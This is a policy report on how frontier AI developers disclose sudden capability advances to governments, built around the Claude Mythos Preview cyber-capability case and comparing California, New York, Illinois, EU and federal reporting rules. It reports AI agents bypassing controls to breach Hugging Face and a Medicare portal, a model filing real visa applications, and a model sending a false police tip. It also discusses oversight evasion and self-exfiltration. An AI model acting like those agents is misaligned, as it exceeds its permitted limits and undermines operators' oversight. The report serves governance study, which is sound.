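# Confidential reporting of sudden AI capability advances to governments

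## What a capability jump is and why a government would want private notice

Confidential capability reporting is an arrangement in which frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, privately tell a government when one of their models shows a capability jump. A capability jump is a gain in what a model can do that is clearly larger, or clearly earlier, than the developer or outside forecasters expected. This definition excludes large gains that everyone expected but can include a modest gain that arrives two years early.

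A capability jump is a finding about what a model can do, whereas an incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, escapes its limits or is compromised by an attacker. A developer can discover that its model writes working cyberattacks without any incident having occurred. Most current US reporting rules are triggered by incidents, so they may not cover that discovery.

### The Claude Mythos case

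Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, made a discovery of this kind in February 2026, when it saw early signs of very strong general ability while training Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and safety, records that the company then held a 24-hour internal review, the first it had held before opening a model to staff, and began widespread internal use on 24 February.

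Nicholas Carlini, whom Anthropic pays to attack its own models, tested its new model that month. He found numerous ways into widely used systems "within hours", according to a Bloomberg feature quoted in Hot Air's *Is Anthropic's Next AI Model a Threat to Everything* (2026). Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's frontier red team, warned the company's executives of a national security risk.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, until then Anthropic's best model. In one test, the models wrote exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to break into a system, for flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, across roughly a thousand open-source projects, Opus 4.6 got no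 further than a single crash at the third of five severity levels, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched targets. The Firefox trials left out the sandbox that shields a real browser, so the 181 successes overstate the danger to an ordinary user. But in a separate browser attack, Mythos Preview combined four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for these tasks; the skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning.

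The public learned about Mythos by accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store open to anyone, including a draft announcement of the model. In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic formally announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began.

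It is less clear when the US government learned. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model's full capabilities "prior to any external release". The statement gives no date, and "external release" could mean either early customer access or the April launch. Some customers were testing the model by 26 March, and Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), mentions partners who had used it for several weeks. If that early access counts, officials heard by about the middle of March. If only the April launch counts, the first briefing could have come after the leak, but not long after, because Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that Anthropic was "privately warning top government officials". The Miami Herald, citing a company official,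 reported that the talks included staff from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models.

### Four kinds of jump

Mythos is a clear example of a trained model that is more capable than forecast. The developer learns of the jump during training or in the first tests, when nobody else has the model.

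A skill can also go unnoticed in a model already on the market until somebody finds a better way to prompt it, or builds software around it (a scaffold) that lets it work through a long task alone. A developer's tests show only the minimum a model can do. One outside assessment of Mythos Preview's skill at AI research had so little time that Anthropic treated the scores as a lower bound. Attackers may discover a skill before the developer does. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The incident also revealed what a released model could do when used by determined attackers. When a skill emerges this way, the developer may not learn of it early enough to give anyone advance notice.

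Another kind of advance is a research discovery that lets developers make progress with fewer resources, whether or not a finished model shows the benefit yet. Anthropic traced much of Mythos Preview's gain to specific advances by its human researchers. It gave outside reviewers some further detail but withheld the substance from the public as too sensitive. Such a discovery is hard to report because describing it comes close to explaining how to reproduce it.

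The last kind is a rise in the rate of progress. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmark results into one score per model and plots the scores of its best models over time. It then fits one straight line to the earlier stretch and another to the later, and divides the second slope by the first. For the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the break between the lines falls. The error bars are wide, partly because few existing tests are hard enough to measure the model. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

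The worry behind this kind of jump is AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop better ones. IFP describes a scenario in which leaps the size of Mythos arrive every week or every day. Anthropic concluded that AI help had not caused the bend in its own capability curve. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that overall progress would speed up less than twofold because testing new ideas also requires scarce computing power. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

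So one model combined three of these kinds of jump: a surprising skill, a secret method and a steeper trend. A rule that required reports only on finished models would have revealed the exploits but not the method behind them.

### Why outsiders do not know

Internal deployment keeps knowledge of a capability jump inside the company. The term refers to a developer's own use of a model, often before public release or without one. Staff write code with the model, run experiments on it and learn what it is good at, all without leaving a public trace.

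Capability evaluations test what a model can do in a given field, such as cyberattack or biology. Some are fixed benchmarks, while others resemble real work in the field. In one, Carlini and colleagues put a model in a container cut off from the internet, gave it a program's source code and asked it to find a security flaw. The model could read, run and debug the code until it either produced a working attack or reported that no bug existed. The developer picks the tests, runs most of them and decides who else may test the model. Anthropic, for example, invited some outsiders to run tests before release, including the evaluators METR and Epoch AI and some government organisations.

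The more carefully a company checks a model before release, the longer it alone knows what the model can do. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (Mulani and Whittlestone, 2023) predicted that safety practices of this sort would widen the lag between developing a capability and announcing it. The Mythos case supports that prediction, since the company held the model back out of caution.

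### What private notice could buy

The first reason a government would want private notice is to gain time to repair software flaws. On 7 April maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 partner organisations had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June. Graham told Axios (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026) that other developers would release models of similar power in six to 18 months, and defenders had about that long to work.

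Those partners got their head start from Anthropic, but a government can reach organizations that a company would miss. Staff of the telecommunications company Comcast, writing for Aspen Digital, argue that no single developer can see the whole range of technology that critical infrastructure runs on, so a company choosing its own partners will leave whole sectors out. (Comcast has an interest in who gets access.) A government can also summon people. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of the largest US banks to warn them.

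The other benefit is better decisions, though the record here is mixed. CISA got a briefing before launch, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported two weeks after launch that the agency still had no access to the model. Access came around the start of June, and Defense One (2026) reported that even then the White House cyber office had set no clear parameters for using it. On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, over what the company called a narrow flaw in them; service returned on 30 June. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, calls the episode a "pickup game" in which both sides invented the rules as they went, and wants a standing confidential channel instead. That is a reasonable lesson, but officials had known about the model for more than two months by then and still improvised. Early notice seems to help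 only an agency that has the staff, access and authority to act on it.

### Leaks and racing

There are two standing objections to private notice. The first is that a report may leak to the press, competitors or a foreign intelligence service. The second is that the news may set off a race, whether or not it leaks. Rivals who learn that a goal is within reach may hurry towards it, perhaps skimping on safety, while governments may press their own developers to stay ahead.

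Mythos gives some evidence on leaks. The model's existence became known through Anthropic's own publishing software, without any official's involvement. The private warnings to government reached the press within days, although the model's existence was already public by then. Later in the spring, the company was investigating possible unauthorised access to the model itself, according to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*. A developer is at least as likely a source of leaks as an agency, and a reporting channel adds more places where a leak could start.

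The Mythos case is weaker evidence about racing. About a week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Bessent held a call on AI security. The heads of Alphabet, OpenAI and Microsoft were on the call with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report. A call with rivals is an uncomfortable place to share confidential news about one company's model, but those rivals already knew from the leak that Mythos existed, and OpenAI was finalising a similar model. Anthropic itself raised the competitive stakes in its public announcement, writing that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

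### Publishing instead

If secrets leak anyway, a developer might do better to publish, which is what IFP generally prefers. In its 2026 report on automated AI research, it asks developers to disclose, among many other things, how their models score on research tasks, how much AI research they delegate to AI, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. Outside experts could then check the companies' interpretation of the trend. IFP thinks the competitive disadvantage would be manageable because most frontier companies in the US and China probably already understand the industry-wide technical facts. It also points out that publication used to be normal. For example, OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture and training in detail in 2020. IFP wants these disclosures to be voluntary and thinks the law should require companies to publish only how they manage risk.

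IFP also makes an exception for some particularly sensitive information, which may be suitable only for the US government, and says that details of cutting-edge breakthroughs, especially those that foreign companies lack, may be unsuitable for publication. This exception covers much of the information about capability jumps, because a jump is nearly always something competitors do not have yet, and IFP's argument that openness does little harm assumes they already have it. The argument is strongest for the fact that a jump has occurred and weakest for the method that produced it.

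Disclosure can be partial. Anthropic held back documents about flaws it could not yet describe safely, but published their cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that would let readers later confirm it had the findings when it claimed to. The rules of a channel can also be public even when the reports are secret. Aspen Digital's contributors want public rules for decisions about early access, like the policies software companies publish for handling bug reports. By contrast, Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed today*, reported in August that the White House would share the details only with companies that might join its voluntary vetting scheme.

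### The parts of a channel, and two early designs

Any private channel has to settle six matters, all of which Anthropic and the officials it briefed worked out as they went.

- The trigger is the fact or finding that creates a duty to report. For Mythos it could have been the early signs in training, Carlini's evening in Bali or the Firefox score.
- The reporting clock is the time a developer has between a defined starting event and the filing of a report.
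- The recipient is the office that gets it. Anthropic briefed several.
- The contents can run from a one-line warning to full test results or the research method.
- Secrecy covers who may read the report and what happens to anyone who passes it on.
- Permitted use is what the government may do with the information. Officials might be free to warn banks, for example, but not to build a penalty case on the report.

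Mulani and Whittlestone sketched answers to most of these for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2023, shortly after three developers promised the UK government early access to their models. They thought this access would come too late to close what they called a "foresight gap". Under their voluntary pilot, developers would send the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence a "training run report" on a model's evaluation results and its use of computing power, ideally at least a month before training began and again a month before release, with updates in between. A policy manager and two experts would read the reports, and Mulani and Whittlestone expected such a small, well-guarded unit to keep them secret. Their more concrete worry was that companies might stop running tests if they had to share the results, so they suggested assurances about how the information would be used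 and perhaps protection from liability. But their timetable follows the stages of training, so a startling result could go unreported until the next scheduled update.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) introduced the distinction between findings and events. It lists evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattack or weapons development, separately from incidents and near misses (events that could readily have become incidents but did not). Later proposals for coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities focus on such findings. The paper also proposes sharing reports among developers. Under its principle of reciprocity, a developer that contributes reports receives other developers' reports on risks and safeguards, which rewards joining and excludes free riders. But the risk reports include dangerous capabilities,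 so news of a jump could reach the companies best placed to race. Kolt and colleagues would share training methods and other commercial secrets only with governments, but they concede that this information overlaps with risk and safety information and that they have no precise definition to separate the two.

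## What frontier developers must already tell governments

Most reporting duties so far cover events rather than findings. A frontier developer must tell the State of California within 15 days if it loses control of a model and somebody is hurt, but no US law sets a deadline for reporting a test result showing that a model could escape its controls and hurt people. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US requirement to publicly disclose "alarming new capabilities" before they cause concrete harm.

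As of December 2026, two laws written for AI developers bind them: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act. New York and Illinois have passed laws very similar to California's, but their reporting duties begin on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has issued a demand and some guidance, but no statute backs either.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours to the police or another suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

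- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

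"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

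Three of the four categories require harm. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to file an incident report with the state until somebody was hurt or some other catastrophic harm followed. The deception category requires no harm, but it concerns how a model behaves rather than how skilled it is, so a test result like Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits fits none of the four.

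California considered going further by requiring developers to disclose when a model exceeded the capability thresholds in their own safety protocols, according to an Assembly committee's description of amendments to the bill while it was pending. Legislators later merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and, according to a later Assembly analysis, narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm. Part of the earlier idea survives in the transparency report, in which a large developer must summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it deploys a new model. But that report is public, and the developer may wait until the day of release to publish it.

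### The three-monthly summaries

SB 53 separately requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, even if no incident has occurred. This is the closest the law comes to requiring a confidential capability report. A capability jump could well appear in such a summary, because it's hard to assess the risk of using a model without describing what it can do.

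The schedule is the main weakness. A developer files every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to the office. If Anthropic had filed a summary on 23 February 2026, the day before staff began using Mythos Preview widely, its next three-month summary would have been due in late May, more than six weeks after the company publicly announced the model. The law provides for written updates "as appropriate" but sets no deadline for them.

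The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what a summary must contain. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a model that turns a mediocre hacker into an excellent one may not count. The definition does not mention AI research automation, although a developer might conclude that faster research makes its models more likely to evade control. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out the law, lists fully automated AI research among the challenges California still has to meet.

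The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Both summaries and incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain them by request. The law's reporting section, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces in full, still allows the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

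The section gives them no equivalent power over the internal-use summaries. So if a developer described a capability jump in one, officials at a state emergency agency would read it first, and they would have no express authority to pass it to CAISI or anyone else better equipped to judge it. That may help keep the jump secret, but it makes the report unlikely to help anyone patch software or prepare for an attack.

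### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same four kinds of incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final New York law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still listed a start date of 1 January 2027 when the site checked the text in late October. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July and that most of its provisions also take effect on 1 January 2027.

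The final texts, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, differ from California's mainly in their reporting deadlines and in who receives the reports.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting begins | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief |
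| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| What officials may expressly forward | Incident reports | Incident reports and summaries | Incident reports |
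| Exempt from public-records requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the 72-hour window considerably shorter than California's. When the window starts matters at least as much as how long it is. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to believe that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't reached a formal conclusion, so a company cannot gain time by leaving its internal investigation open.

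New York also has the most useful arrangement for capability findings. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) places the new office under the state's superintendent of financial services. The office may forward internal-use summaries as well as incident reports to other government bodies, and the New York public-records exemption still covers whatever it forwards. Federal officials could therefore learn of a capability jump through New York, but only if a developer had included it in a summary, and possibly three months late.

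Illinois also requires an annual independent audit from 2028, the first such requirement in any state. The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, which must explain how it defines and assesses dangerous capability thresholds. They might notice that a company had ignored a model crossing one of these thresholds, but probably long after it happened.

A capability jump with no incident would not trigger the 15-day or 72-hour reporting deadline in any of the three states. In each state, officials can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent, and a developer may then meet the state's incident-reporting duty by complying with the federal standard. New York will require developers to send it copies of those federal reports at the same time. Because these provisions concern incident reporting, a new federal incident standard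 would not by itself require developers to report capability jumps that involve no incident.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to basing the duty to report on capability. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classifies such models as having "systemic risk". The developer must give notice within two weeks of the model reaching these capabilities or of learning that it will.

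In practice, a developer usually determines whether it must notify the Commission by counting the computation used in training. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A company planning a large training run can therefore know that it must notify before it knows what the model will be able to do, and it would send the same notice whether the model's capabilities proved disappointing or startling. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to protection for trade secrets, so the notice is not entirely confidential.

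The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show how they comply with the Act, asks for more detail. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model, including its capabilities, evaluation results and safeguards. A capability jump would belong in that report even if nothing had gone wrong. However, the report is due when the developer places the model on the European market, so a developer that keeps a model for its own staff may have months before it has to file one.

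The Act's duty to report incidents resembles the American ones, but its deadline is vaguer. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that developers of the most powerful models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. Such incidents involve death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. Under the Commission's non-binding guidance, they include cybersecurity breaches. A test result that harms nobody is not a serious incident, even under the guidance.

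Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain under the Act, to request only data they strictly need, and to secure the data they hold. This protection is broader than an exemption from public-records requests because it binds the officials who receive the information and covers model reports as well as incident reports.

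### Federal reporting before 2026

The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement that would have covered many capability jumps. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training activities, how they protected the model weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harmful things. Companies had to report these results whether or not anything had gone wrong.

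In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make this reporting regular. Each quarter, developers would have reported relevant work under way or planned for the next six months, then answered the department's questions. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule. The design had the same timing problem as California's summaries, since a developer could have discovered something alarming just after filing and had no fixed duty to report it until the next quarter. But the reports would have gone to a federal department with national security responsibilities, and they would routinely have included test findings.

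Some voluntary arrangements remain. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after their release. Government testers can therefore discover a capability jump without waiting for a company to announce it, but they depend on the developer to decide when a model is ready to share. The agreements do not create a general legal duty to report a surprising result by a certain date.

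Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 did not create such a duty either, judging by Merken and Scarcella's account of the law three months later. The general laws they surveyed add little. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, but that disclosure is public and is required only after an incident. State data-breach laws apply when personal information is exposed. Bills before Congress would add reporting duties, but none has been enacted.

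### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

The White House began asking developers for more information in October 2026. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that the president had set up the task force after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies. Within days, the task force took its first "action", which Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traced to the discovery that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications.

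The task force told developers to report any incident with one of their models immediately and to repair the damage quickly. Its leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so a developer that ignored the demand would not break a federal reporting law. It might still comply because Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, has threatened uncooperative companies with export controls, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. The word "immediately" is also less exact than 72 hours and doesn't specify a starting event, so a company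 could read it as running from the incident, the first suspicion or the end of an investigation.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a reporting process. According to Stan, the process is intended to cover early warnings of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and other issues. The named examples are all security failures, and the October demand concerned incidents, though "other issues" could in principle include a capability jump.

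The same meeting started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. The officials did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, by the software vendor Emergent, describes a call by the task force for agencies to limit the liability of companies that report. But as of 30 November, according to Fischer and Presta, companies themselves still decided how, when and what to report. For now, the demand rests on political pressure, and the reporting process has yet to be set up.

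### The October guidance

The day after that meeting, three federal agencies published more precise definitions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, meaning systems that can carry out tasks by themselves. NIST is the standards institute that houses CAISI, which appears in the document as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name.

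The agencies define a "control incident" as an occurrence in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise either the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's means of human oversight. An incident can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. This definition is much broader than California's, which for most purposes requires harm.

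An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a hacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys, the agencies would not treat that as primarily a control incident, although it could still be a cybersecurity incident. They classify control incidents by their source, an AI system, and cybersecurity incidents by their target, a computer system or information, so one event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network unprompted.

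A control near miss is an occurrence that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming a control incident but did not become one. The ninth practice is headed "Notify Government". *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes channels through which companies can share information on incidents and near misses with the three agencies. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) also presents the practices as voluntary. The practices create no deadline that a regulator could enforce.

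Even read generously, the definitions leave out most capability jumps. Mythos Preview followed instructions when Carlini and his colleagues asked it for exploits, so even a spectacular success in such a test is not a control incident. The near-miss definition requires an occurrence, and it would be a stretch to apply it to a test that went as planned, even if the new skill arguably creates a foreseeable risk of a future escape. The agencies' containment advice tells companies to design their security on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, but the agencies have not made such skills a trigger for a report.

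### How the rules handled real incidents

The breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is the best test so far of the incident rules. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure.

California officials nevertheless said that the incident fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Their conclusion is understandable, because the statute's loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury, and its catastrophic-harm category requires damage on a scale that nobody has attributed to this breach. One could perhaps argue that the deception category applied, but it also requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois would probably reach the same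 result next year, since their shorter deadlines matter only if an incident is reportable. Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition.

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act clearly required a report, because the breach caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The agencies' October guidance fits the breach far better, since its definition of a control incident covers agents that bypass their developer's controls without instruction. But the guidance is voluntary and came out three months too late to apply.

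The breach also revealed an ability to get out of a test environment and into another company's systems. If OpenAI had discovered this ability in a well-contained test, Californian law would not have required an incident report and the EU's definition would not have applied. Under the federal guidance, the company would have had neither a control incident nor an obvious near miss to report. The government would have had less right to learn of that finding than of the actual breach, even though it would have had more time to act on it.

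Anthropic's two cases are smaller but show more about reporting deadlines. In the first, the company asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. Hoefer considers it very close to the control incident that the federal guidance describes, but it falls far short of a critical safety incident under state law.

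In the other case, a model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting it. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Even if SB 53 had covered the tip, its 15-day deadline would have started only when Anthropic discovered it in late September. New York's 72-hour deadline could at most have shortened the time between detection and notification. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA also covers the period before detection. It recommends that companies monitor for unexpected activity and give outsiders a way to report incidents to them.

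OpenAI knew for a month that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, before it told the Australian government by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. A reporting deadline like New York's, which starts running when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, is meant to prevent that kind of wait. Emailing the public inbox was a separate failure, which a deadline would not prevent unless the rules also specified whom to contact.

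## Proposed channels for reporting capabilities

Five proposals from 2026 would give the US government an earlier or fuller view of what frontier models can do. Only two would require developers to report a new capability by a fixed deadline even when nothing has gone wrong. One is a House bill, the misleadingly titled AI Incident Reporting Act. The other is a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and its deadline applies only to AI research automation. The remaining three rely mainly on periodic summaries, outside auditors or government tests before release. Congress has enacted none of the five. A 2024 paper had already worked out how a capability report might move through government.

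### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposes a system in which finders discover a capability, a coordinator collects the evidence, and defenders act on it. The paper takes its definition of a dual-use capability from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The term covers high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make weapons, exploiting software flaws automatically or evading human control through deception.

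If a developer's testers found before release that a model was very good at breaking into industrial software, the developer would send its evidence to the coordinator, a single office inside the US government that would receive both compulsory and voluntary reports. An independent researcher could also make such a discovery. The coordinator would forward the noteworthy reports to a working group of defending agencies, with one agency leading on each type of risk. Those agencies would work out what the capability endangers and how to respond. They might also need help from private companies, such as firms that rent out computing power, which can tighten their security and keep records of who uses it. In the paper's own cyber example, the government and the developer use the model's ability to defend critical infrastructure. The public would hear later, because the system is meant to give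 defenders as much time as possible.

The scheme is loosely based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure in software. In that practice, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, sometimes through a neutral coordinator, and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it. O'Brien and colleagues keep the private first notice and the coordinator. They also want AI developers to publish rules for receiving reports from outside researchers, as software companies do, and officials to rank capability reports by urgency, adapting the system they already use for software flaws.

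The comparison is weakest on repair. A software maker can remove a flaw by issuing a patch for users to install. An AI developer can restrict its own model, but it cannot stop competitors from building models with the same ability, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that less advanced models may catch up. Defenders therefore have to fix everything the capability could be used to attack, which takes far longer than a single patch.

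Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed objected that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. A company that is unsure what counts might swamp the coordinator by reporting everything to avoid liability. As an example of this problem, O'Brien and colleagues cite the recent troubles of the CyberTipline, which collects reports of child sexual abuse material. Or the company might not report at all, fearing that legal protections would not cover a report outside the definition. They propose that NIST or an outside body work with the companies to develop a common vocabulary for reports. That would help, but somebody would still have to measure the capabilities, and O'Brien and colleagues say they do not try to solve the shortage of good evaluations.

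The proposal lost its legal basis seven months after publication, when President Trump revoked the executive order that required the reports it was meant to strengthen. Congress has not created a coordinator since. Something like the cyber example happened anyway in 2026, when Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with partner organisations. But Anthropic acted as its own coordinator and chose which defenders got access, and CISA had to wait.

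### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill comes closest to compelling the reports that O’Brien and colleagues had in mind. The House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9477, would require developers to tell the Secretary of Commerce about seven categories of "reportable activity":

- Behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain access without authorisation. Behaviour that appears only in a test designed to elicit it does not count, provided the model is not in production and the behaviour does not indicate what it would do there.
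- Theft of model weights, an attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out without permission.
- Capabilities that could materially help offensive cyber operations against important software or infrastructure, at a level that could seriously endanger national security or public safety.
- Evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.
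- Capabilities that could materially help people develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons when they would otherwise lack the ability, again at a level that could pose serious risks.
- Near misses, in which a serious event of one of the types above was reasonably likely and only luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented it.
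- Any other capability or incident that the Secretary adds by regulation.

The cyber, weapons and AI-research categories do not require an incident. Mythos Preview's success at writing Firefox exploits would probably have been reportable, even though the model was following instructions in a test.

Read literally, the words "when unprompted" limit the AI-research category to models that start improving AI systems without being asked, which could leave it almost empty. Anthropic's staff reported large productivity gains from Mythos Preview, but under this reading those gains would not qualify because staff were giving the model instructions. The drafters may have meant something looser, such as research ability that appears without elaborate prompting, but the bill does not define the term.

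A developer would have to report within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that a reportable activity had occurred. The Secretary could shorten that deadline, and would have to do so when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The first report would only have to cover what the developer knew at the time about the capability, when it was discovered and what it might mean for national security. Supplementary reports would follow.

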